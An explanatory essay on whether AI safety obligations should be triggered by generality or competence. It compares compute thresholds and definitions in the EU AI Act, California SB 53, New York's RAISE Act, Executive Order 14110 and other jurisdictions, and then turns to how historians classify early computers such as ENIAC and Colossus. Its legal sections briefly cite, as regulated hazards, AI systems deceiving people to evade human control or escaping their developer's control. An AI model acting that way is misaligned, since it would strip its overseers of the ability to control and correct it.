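# Should AI safety obligations be triggered by generality or by competence?

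## The question and the terms it uses

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties on the companies that develop it, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents to the government, or securing models against theft. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product such as a chatbot. Most AI is not dangerous enough to justify the expense of these duties, so legislators also have to specify which models the duties cover.

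Lawmakers are making this choice now. The European Union has the AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives proposed a national law, the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it would focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models", as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

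The phrase "most advanced" can refer to generality, the ability to do a great many kinds of task, or to competence, the ability to do some task extremely well. Models often have both, but a law that bases its duties on generality will not cover exactly the same models as one that bases them on competence.

Leaving the term undefined also has drawbacks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that some companies would overcomply out of caution, while others would break the rule unintentionally and be punished. The public would also suffer, through weaker protection and more lawsuits over the rule's scope.

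### Trigger, generality and competence

The trigger is the condition in a rule that determines whether a duty applies to a model or its developer. If a law required outside testing for any model that can find exploitable flaws in widely used software, that ability would be the trigger.

Many triggers contain a number, and these are usually called thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Several of its examples come from outside AI, such as the US limit of 100 parts per million on lead in children's products. Other triggers contain no number, such as "significant generality" in the EU AI Act.

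Generality, or breadth, is how many different kinds of task a model can do, including tasks nobody built it for. A chatbot that translates letters, debugs programs and drafts meal plans is more general than a program that only translates. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out a six-step scale of generality for AI agents (systems that pursue goals with limited human direction). The bottom step is no ability at any task. The next step is mastery of a single task, such as one game, with no carry-over even to closely related tasks. The top step is the whole range of human cognitive work.

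People faced a version of this problem with the first electronic computers, such as the ENIAC of the 1940s, when they had to decide at what point a machine stopped being a tool for one job. The answer can depend on what its builders intended, what people used it for, or what they could have made it do. Anyone who wants to regulate "general-purpose" models has to choose among the same three criteria.

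Competence is how well a model does a task or set of tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is very competent at chess, even if it can do nothing else. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) call this property "performance". Above their lowest level, they grade it against people who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

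Calling a model competent means little without naming the task. Morris and colleagues rate spelling and grammar checkers as "Expert", which means at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but these tools don't need audits for catastrophic risk. A safety rule needs to target hazardous competence, meaning competence at a task that can cause serious harm.

Generality and competence are different properties, but the usual definition of generality depends on competence. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance. An ordinary chatbot covers a huge range of tasks if the target is a passable answer, but a much narrower range if the target is the work of a top specialist. So a legislator who writes "general" into a rule also sets, perhaps without noticing, a standard for how well the model must do each task.

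### Harm, trigger and proxy

Arguments about AI rules often conflate the harm that lawmakers want to prevent, the property they want to test for, and the quantity that somebody actually measures. In banking, the harm is a failure at one bank that spreads through the economy. The property is whether a bank matters enough to the financial system for its failure to spread. The quantity is the size of its balance sheet. According to the California Report, US banks with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets count as "systemically important" and get heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Balance sheet size is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the property of interest, so a bank with $240 billion might still bring others down.

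In an AI rule, the harm might be a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and the trigger might be competence at finding and exploiting software flaws. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10²⁶ FLOP has become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months.

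Governments like this proxy largely because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it, if only to budget for it. Governments often learn what the model can do only after it has been trained, or even released. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research organisation GovAI, adds that training compute correlates with what models can do and that outsiders can verify it. The paper calls training compute the most suitable metric currently available for a first filter, but an imperfect proxy for risk.

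A statute can use a proxy as its trigger without naming the property its drafters had in mind. A law that covers every model above 10²⁶ FLOP does this. Debates about such laws easily go wrong because people argue about different questions. When one person objects that large models are not always dangerous and another replies that compute is easy to count, both are right, but the point about measurement doesn't answer the objection about harm.

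The labels do not always make clear what a threshold measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds on risk, on capability (roughly, competence) and on compute. It observes that some writers have used "risk thresholds" for the boundaries between the EU AI Act's risk categories, although those boundaries do not specify how likely or severe a harm would be.

Even a direct test of competence measures risk only indirectly, since a highly capable model can still pose little risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that rules with nested proxies are especially prone to drift from their purpose. Its example is the US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per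 second. Commercial computers soon became fast enough to make the initial definition obsolete, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

Something similar may be happening to training compute. The early rules were written with pre-training in mind, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning (a different kind of training) and the computing power a model uses when it runs have both grown in relative importance.

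Adding the compute from later training to the total may not fix this. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, whose reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. At the time, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. If an operation of reasoning training continues to improve a model's abilities more than an operation of pre-training does, a future model could stay well below a legal compute threshold and still far exceed the abilities that the threshold was meant to capture.

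### Two kinds of error

In legal terms, a trigger is overinclusive if it covers harmless models and underinclusive if it leaves out dangerous ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for legislators, who can draw the line too broadly, and so regulate relatively benign models unnecessarily, or draw it too narrowly.

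*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how a rule based on compute could cover too much or too little. Such a rule could include climate modelling, which is benign but needs enormous amounts of computation, and miss misinformation bots, which do harm with little computation.

Leaving a dangerous model out of safety obligations can lead to harm. Covering a harmless one costs its developer money and can also weaken safety work elsewhere. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that a compute threshold may inundate evaluators with large models that have only benign capabilities. Few people can test for dangerous abilities, and testing a climate model leaves them less time for other safety work.

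Lawmakers often can't fix both errors by choosing the compute threshold more carefully. Suppose that a harmless climate model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, while a small, dangerous model that breaks into computer networks took 10²⁴. A threshold below 10²⁴ would cover the hacking model but would also burden the climate model needlessly. Exempting the climate model would require a threshold of 3 × 10²⁶ or higher, which would exempt the hacking model too.

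To classify both models correctly, the rule has to use a different property. Competence at breaking into networks would distinguish them, provided that someone can measure it. A trigger based on generality would leave out both the hacking model and the climate model, because both are narrow.

### Broad or narrow, strong or weak

A rough grid of breadth against competence, similar to but less detailed than the one Morris and colleagues use, shows where the choice between generality and competence makes a difference. "Strong" means performing at roughly their "Expert" level or above. A narrow system has to reach that level at the task it was built for, and a broad system across a good share of what it does.

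| | Weak | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | A small open language model | A current frontier model |
| Narrow | A spam filter | A chess engine or a protein-structure predictor |

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, such as those behind the leading chatbots. An open model is one that its developer lets anyone download, and small ones can run on a laptop. Morris and colleagues rate Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, as general but only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person on most tasks. They rate the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, as narrow and superhuman.

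In the grid, "weak" means only that a system falls short of expert level, so a good spam filter can be weak and still do its job well. Morris and colleagues do not rate spam filters, but they rate detectors of toxic comments, which do similar sorting, as "Competent", meaning at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.

The cells also hide large differences among a system's abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) treats capability and generality as separate dimensions. It proposes a profile of each system across ten mental faculties, because one system can be far above most people at some things and below them at others. Systems also change cells over time. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT in the same cell as Llama 2 in September 2023, and the models behind ChatGPT have improved a lot since then.

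Any sensible trigger will cover the frontier model, which is both broad and strong, and leave out the spam filter, which is neither. The choice of trigger matters in the mixed cells, where a system is broad or strong but not both. A generality trigger covers the small open model, and a competence trigger leaves it out. If the model is harmless, the generality trigger burdens whoever released it for no benefit. A defender of generality could answer that nobody has tried everything a broad model can do, so a model that seems harmless may be able to do harm that no one has found yet.

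The positions reverse for narrow, strong systems. A generality trigger rightly excludes the chess engine Stockfish, but for the same reason it excludes an equally narrow program for breaking into computer networks, which is a much worse result. A trigger based on hazardous competence would cover the hacking program and still exclude the chess engine. *Frontier AI Auditing* excludes narrow systems from its definition of frontier AI, though it allows that some particularly dangerous ones might need their own thresholds.

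The choice between breadth and competence matters more in practice if many systems are broad but not competent, or competent but narrow. If the two properties always rose together, there would be almost no such systems, and lawmakers could use whichever property was easier to measure.

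## What current laws use as their trigger

The main laws on advanced AI draw on both generality and competence. Most of them describe a broad kind of model, add a threshold for training compute, and mention competence somewhere, though not always in the trigger. If a law joins two tests with "and", a model has to pass both before a duty applies, while "or" means that passing one is enough.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

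The AI Act has two tiers. The lower tier covers every "general-purpose AI model", and the upper tier covers those that also carry "systemic risk". Lower-tier duties are mostly paperwork. Developers must document the model, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Safety duties start in the upper tier. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, developers of upper-tier models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

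To count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act, a model must show "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of products, and the definition excludes models still in research or prototyping. The Act's best-known generality test therefore requires competence as well as generality. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, bases the definition on the same two properties (quoted in Open Future, 2025).

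The competence half of this test is weak, because the Act sets no level of performance beyond the single word "competently".

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. The Commission, which enforces these rules, decided that it could not feasibly list the tasks a general-purpose model must do, so it chose an indicator that developers can check themselves.

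The compute figure comes from Recital 98, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on a large amount of data, are general enough. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so a model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. This is a low bar, since a model of that size can run on a laptop.

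Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an earlier working paper had put the figure at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples of models below 10²³ were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The requirement about outputs is a proxy for breadth. The European Commission argues that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many kinds of picture for many purposes.

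Neither proxy is final. A model that meets the indicator but lacks real breadth is not general-purpose, and a model that misses it can still qualify if it turns out to be broad and competent. The guidelines give a series of examples trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the indicative figure, that fall outside the definition:

- Models that only play chess or simulate the weather do not meet the indicator at all, because they generate neither language nor images from text.
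- Models that only transcribe speech, or only generate songs from lyrics, do meet it, but they are still not general-purpose if that is all they can do competently.
- A model for sound effects can produce speech, but the content falls apart over a brief conversation. It does not count either, if sound effects are the only thing it does well.

In the sound-effects example, how broad the model is depends on its competence. Its ability to talk would normally suggest a wide range of uses, but it talks too badly for those uses to count.

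The same reasoning excludes some dangerous models. The hypothetical program from the previous section, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to break into computer networks, would meet the indicator if it wrote its own attack code, because the guidelines treat code as text. But if hacking were the only thing it did competently, it would fall outside the definition, like the transcription model. It could not reach the upper tier either, because only general-purpose models can carry systemic risk in the Act's sense. The Act's safety duties for models would therefore not cover it, however good it was at hacking.

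The EU's obligations for a broad but weak model are modest. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and do not charge for it. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Companies that adapt another developer's model usually have none of these duties, because the Commission treats them as developers of a general-purpose model only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

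The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will enforce the Act based on this reading, so developers have good reason to follow it.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

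High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is an unusual competence test because it names no task, so it does not require anyone to show that the model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The test is also relative to other models, and the European Commission expects the standard to change as they improve. A new model that would have qualified in 2024 might be too far behind the best models to qualify in 2027, even though it could do the same harm.

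A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training starts. In the notification, the developer may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using actual or forecast benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions), but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission will not remove a highly capable model from the tier on the grounds that safeguards have made it safe, because it counts safeguards among the developer's obligations for models in the tier.

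Compute is also the only part of the competence test that currently has a numerical threshold. The Commission can add benchmarks through a delegated act, which is secondary law that fills in the details of a statute. Until it does, according to the guidelines, a developer has to notify the Commission only if its model's compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP or the model is a heavily modified version of one that already qualifies.

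Designation is meant for models that the compute figure misses. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for it, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* summarises as technical inputs, performance on benchmarks and other tests, and further considerations such as the number of users. The kinds of input and output a model handles partly indicate breadth, while benchmark results and the ability to work autonomously are closer to competence. Parameters and training data are proxies, much as compute is. A mediocre model with a hundred million users can still do a lot of damage when it goes wrong, so the number of users matters even though it measures neither breadth nor competence.

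Recital 111 gives the reasoning behind Article 51. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, it attributes systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities" and treats training compute as one approximation of them. It also says thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". Compute may not meet that standard, since the Commission's own examples include narrow models trained with a lot of compute. The Act handles these models correctly only because its separate definition of "general-purpose" already excludes them.

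The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left the definition of a general-purpose model and Article 51 unchanged. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends on how people use a system. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the regulation in full.

The 10²⁵ figure is becoming outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, although Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A review of the compute threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets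 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but it had set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. If that is still the plan, the EU may get a better compute figure well before it has a fully developed test of competence.

### The United States moves away from competence

American rules began with a much more explicit competence test than the EU's. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, a "dual-use foundation model" had to meet several conditions at once. It had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

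The order's examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing these abilities. Of the triggers described here, only this one combined breadth with hazardous competence.

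However, the order used a separate test to decide who had to report to the government. It directed the Commerce Department to write the technical conditions. Until the department did so, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This interim rule included no test of breadth or competence. It would have covered the previous section's climate model, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations but fell outside the order's main definition.

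The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialised model can become dangerous with far less training. But the order's drafters had to name the hazardous field in advance, and the lower threshold did not cover narrow models for hacking.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a performance test that was dropped from the final version. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the May 2024 version covered a model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance test would have covered more efficient future models that reached the same ability with less compute. The final version covered only models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost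 more than $100 million to train, so as computing became cheaper, it would have excluded some models above the compute threshold.

The performance test in the May version used general benchmarks rather than dangerous tasks. It would have covered any model that matched the 2024 frontier at ordinary work, even if no one had shown the model to be hazardous.

California enacted a different law, SB 53, in September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later stages such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and reinforcement learning. The trigger therefore requires both generality and compute, but not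 competence.

"Designed for generality" refers to what the builder intended, and "adaptable" to what people could make the model do. The EU's definition depends only on what the model can do, regardless of how its developer markets it. A Californian company whose coding model turned out to be good at many other tasks might argue that it had never designed the model for generality. The statute doesn't rule out that argument, though it would be hard to sustain for today's leading chatbots.

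SB 53 adds a test of the developer's size. Any frontier developer has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, also has to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models. The revenue test limits these more expensive duties to companies that can afford them, though revenue is not evidence of danger.

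Hazardous competence affects what a company must do about its model, but only after breadth, compute and revenue have brought the company within the law. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Each large developer must set its own thresholds for identifying abilities that could lead to such an incident.

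Legislators narrowed the bill late in its passage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They removed foundation models below the compute threshold, merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the state attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

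Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The Department must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over any direct test of ability. Still, the legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, which may require further legislation.

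New York has largely copied California. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the final version adopts California's definition of covered models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a switch from a compute-based to a revenue-based definition of large developers. The revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

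Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A company therefore cannot avoid it just by training its models elsewhere.

The federal government took a different approach in June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July.

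The government designated particular models without publishing a rule for what breadth, competence or compute would put another developer's model in the same position. The EU can also designate models, but it has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII, and the developer can ask for a reassessment.

### Korea, Singapore and eighteen other jurisdictions

Outside the United States and China, few governments have written a trigger as specific as any of these. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) collects laws, guidance, strategies and proposals published up to 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions with no frontier AI developer, including the EU, Korea, Japan, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Of the 101 documents within its scope, 42 define general-purpose AI or a similar concept, such as generative AI. All the jurisdictions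 except Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have at least one such definition.

Most of these definitions are not about generality. Schwab and colleagues checked 52 of them for six features: large scale, a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and high potential impact. Just over two thirds do not mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. Eighteen mention none of the six, because they define generative AI by the content it produces. Such a definition covers a program that writes only limericks but may exclude a very capable system that produces no text, images or sound.

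Competence is rarer still in national rules. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one definition that refers to a variety of tasks, but only the EU, Japan, Kenya, Korea and the United Kingdom have one that refers to advanced performance. Only the EU has all six features across its definitions. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly circular, because they built their list of features partly from the AI Act.

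Like fourteen other jurisdictions, Singapore takes the typical approach of bringing a model into scope through a written description, the type of content the model produces, or both. None of its five definitions is in binding law. Its 2026 guidelines on personal data in generative AI define the technology but contain no provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or incident reporting, the areas the survey covers.

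Korea is closer to the EU. They are the only jurisdictions in the survey that add a power to designate models and what the survey calls a capability trigger, meaning a numerical threshold such as training compute or parameter count. Korea also considers how people use a model. Its definitions refer to scale, training data, advanced performance and impact, but not to a variety of tasks. On paper, Korea therefore comes nearer than the EU or California to a trigger without generality, although a numerical threshold is still only a proxy. Its 2025 Framework Act and 2026 Enforcement Decree require developers and companies that deploy AI to assess and manage risk.

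Only five of the twenty binding documents in Schwab and colleagues' sample define general-purpose AI or a similar term, while nearly half of the non-binding ones do. Legislators may avoid the term because a definition in a binding law determines who has to pay for testing, whereas a vague one in a strategy paper does little harm. Another possible reason is that many of the binding documents regulate courts, online services or other users of AI, and may not need to single out a class of models.

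### The triggers compared

The hypothetical hacking program, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and limited to one skill, would fall outside the EU's definition because it is narrow, and outside the California and New York laws because it is both narrow and trained with too little compute. Executive Order 14110 would not have covered it either, because its main definition required a wide range of uses and its reporting rule set a lower compute threshold only for biological models. An order against a named model, like the Commerce Department's, could perhaps have covered it, but only after officials had learned that it existed.

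| Rule | Generality test | Competence test | Compute figure | How the tests join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | "Significant generality" and a wide range of tasks | Does those tasks "competently", with no level given | 10²³ FLOP, in non-binding guidelines | Generality and competence; compute and type of output are only indicators |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Must already be general-purpose | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption that developers can contest | General-purpose, and either highly capable or designated |
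| California SB 53 | Broad data, designed for generality, adaptable to many tasks | None | 10²⁶ operations | Generality and compute; heavier duties also require revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | None | 10²⁶ operations | As in California |
| Executive Order 14110, main definition (revoked) | Applicable across a wide range of contexts | High performance at dangerous tasks | None, but at least tens of billions of parameters | Generality and competence |
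| Executive Order 14110, reporting rule (revoked) | None | None | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Either compute figure |
| Commerce Department action, June 2026 | None published | None published | None published | Officials named the models |
| Korea | None in its definitions | Refers to advanced performance | A numerical threshold | Designation and context of use also count |
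| Singapore | In some definitions | None | None | Written description, type of output, or both |

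## How historians decide whether an early computer was general-purpose

California's and the EU's definitions differ on whether a developer's intentions matter. Since the 1970s, historians have argued over a similar choice in deciding which computers of the 1940s were general-purpose. These machines were much simpler than AI models, and historians can often trace what each switch did, but they still disagree, mostly because they apply different criteria.

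Some of the disagreement is about labels. *Colossus and Programmability* (Haigh and Priestley, 2018) separates terms that people used at the time ("actors' categories") from terms that a historian defines later and applies to every machine ("analysts' categories"). As an actors' category, "computer" included the ENIAC, because the C in its name stood for "Computer". It did not include Colossus, a British codebreaking machine, because nobody called Colossus a computer until many years after it had shut down.

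The Oxford English Dictionary records no use of "programmable" before 1953, so the word can only be a later label for these early computers. Historians who apply it therefore need to define it, but Haigh and Priestley could not find one who had. By the 1950s, computer specialists commonly distinguished general-purpose computers from special-purpose ones. Users could reprogram a general-purpose computer for different kinds of task, while a special-purpose one ran a fixed program for a job such as guiding missiles or collecting tolls.

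### Six criteria

Historians usually start by asking whether users could specify new sequences of operations. Being able to enter new numbers into a fixed calculation is not enough.

Some machines can also branch, which means the result of one operation can determine which operation comes next. A program for finding a square root, for example, can keep improving its estimate until the error is small enough. Without branching, the programmer has to set the number of repetitions in advance.

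Long calculations also require a machine to store intermediate results and reuse them. Otherwise a person has to write down each result and feed it back in. In 1945, George Stibitz, who built early computers at Bell Labs, made storing and reusing results part of his definition of a computer.

Universality is a stricter test. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that, given the right instructions, could do any calculation that any other computing machine could do. Turing's machine had unlimited memory, so no physical computer fully matches it. Historians therefore ask whether a machine would be universal if it had enough time and memory.

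Universality in practice is harder to define. One reasonable definition is that people could program the actual machine by ordinary methods, and that it was fast and large enough to run a wide range of useful programs. This is a matter of degree and depends partly on competence, much like the usual definition of generality for AI models.

Historians can also check whether people actually used a machine on varied problems. Records of use are good evidence, but they reflect the users' needs and luck as well as the machine's abilities. For example, a bomb can destroy a versatile computer before anyone has tried it on many kinds of problems.

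### From the ABC to the Baby

John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, began building the Atanasoff-Berry Computer (ABC) in 1939 with a student, Clifford Berry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, it contained about 300 vacuum tubes, which are electronic switches with no moving parts. It was designed only to solve systems of linear equations, in which several equations share the same unknowns. *Faster, Faster*, a history of the ENIAC, says the ABC could handle up to thirty unknowns. Users could change the equations but not the sequence of operations.

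The ABC's card reader introduced errors, so the machine never worked reliably, and development stopped in 1942. Atanasoff had pointed out that many problems in physics can be written as systems of linear equations, so a reliable ABC could have been useful for many purposes. Historians still class it as special-purpose, presumably because the user would have had to turn each problem into equations.

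Konrad Zuse, a German civil engineer, completed the Z3 in Berlin in 1941 to spare engineers long calculations by hand. It used about 2,000 relays (electrically driven mechanical switches), stored 64 numbers and performed roughly one operation a second. Users punched their instructions into a strip of film. They could program any formula using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, but they could not make the machine branch, which means choosing its next instruction based on an earlier result. The Z3 ran only small test calculations, some for aircraft design, before an air raid destroyed it in December 1943.

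Historians know the Z3 mainly from Zuse's 1941 patent application and later reconstructions. Rojas (2026) recounts in *The Reconstructions of Konrad Zuse's Z3 Computer* that Zuse's company built the first replica in the early 1960s to support his patent claim, relying partly on his memory. Rojas writes that the original is nevertheless widely regarded as the first working computer that was freely programmable, fully automatic and binary.

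Tommy Flowers, a telecommunications engineer at the British Post Office, designed Colossus to help break the cipher that protected Germany's highest-level military messages. The German cipher machine had twelve wheels, and the codebreakers had to find each wheel's starting position. Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Contextualizing Colossus*, describe the hardest part as setting five of the wheels, which had 22 million possible combinations. The mathematician Bill Tutte found a statistical method that could start with just two of the wheels. It required 1,271 passes through the message, one for each pair of starting positions.

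The first Colossus, which had about 1,600 vacuum tubes, started work in early 1944, and ten existed by the end of the war. The machine read the message from a loop of paper tape at up to 5,000 characters a second. Operators could choose which signals it compared and what it counted, and historians disagree about whether this was programming.

IBM built the Harvard Mark I for long scientific calculations at Howard Aiken's computing laboratory. Its users punched instructions into paper tape, so they could specify new sequences of arithmetic as easily as Zuse could. The machine as built could not branch, so to repeat a block of instructions, users punched extra copies of it or glued the ends of the tape together to make a loop. The Mark I was used to produce mathematical tables and work on military problems well into the 1950s.

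The US Army paid for the ENIAC because it needed firing tables, which gunners use to set a gun's angle for a given range. A person with a desk calculator took several hours to compute one trajectory, and a mechanical analyser took about twenty minutes. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert, at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed an electronic machine that would take a minute or two. When the ENIAC ran its first programs in 1945, it had over 18,000 vacuum tubes and could add 5,000 numbers a second. *Faster, Faster* estimates that it was about 500 times faster than any machine built from relays.

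Users programmed the ENIAC by plugging in cables and setting switches, which took at least a day for a typical problem. The machine could branch, because one of its units could change the program's path in response to earlier results. *Faster, Faster* concludes that it "truly was a general-purpose numeric computer", even though nobody would have built it without the need for firing tables. The ENIAC therefore counts as general-purpose if historians go by what it could do, but not if they go by why it was built. Its use also supports calling it general-purpose, since one of its earliest jobs was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

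In 1948, the ENIAC's users changed it to follow coded instructions set on banks of switches. This made the machine easier to apply to new problems by cutting the time to set one up from a day to a few hours. But it ran considerably more slowly, because it could no longer carry out several operations at once.

Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn built the Manchester Baby largely to test a new kind of memory, which stored digits as spots of charge on a cathode-ray tube. On 21 June 1948 it became the first electronic computer to run a program held in its own memory. Its users could change the program without rewiring the machine, but the program and its data had to share a memory of only 32 words of 32 binary digits each. Its first program took 52 minutes to find the largest factor of 262,144 other than the number itself.

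### Whether Colossus was programmable

Randell (1980), in *The COLOSSUS*, makes the original case for Colossus's generality. The British government had kept the machine secret for decades, but in 1975 it released some captioned photographs. The captions mention "conditional (branching) logic" and logic functions that operators could set with patch panels or switches. Randell also interviewed people who had worked on the project. Although he described Colossus as special-purpose, he thought its flexibility and programming method were most like the ENIAC's.

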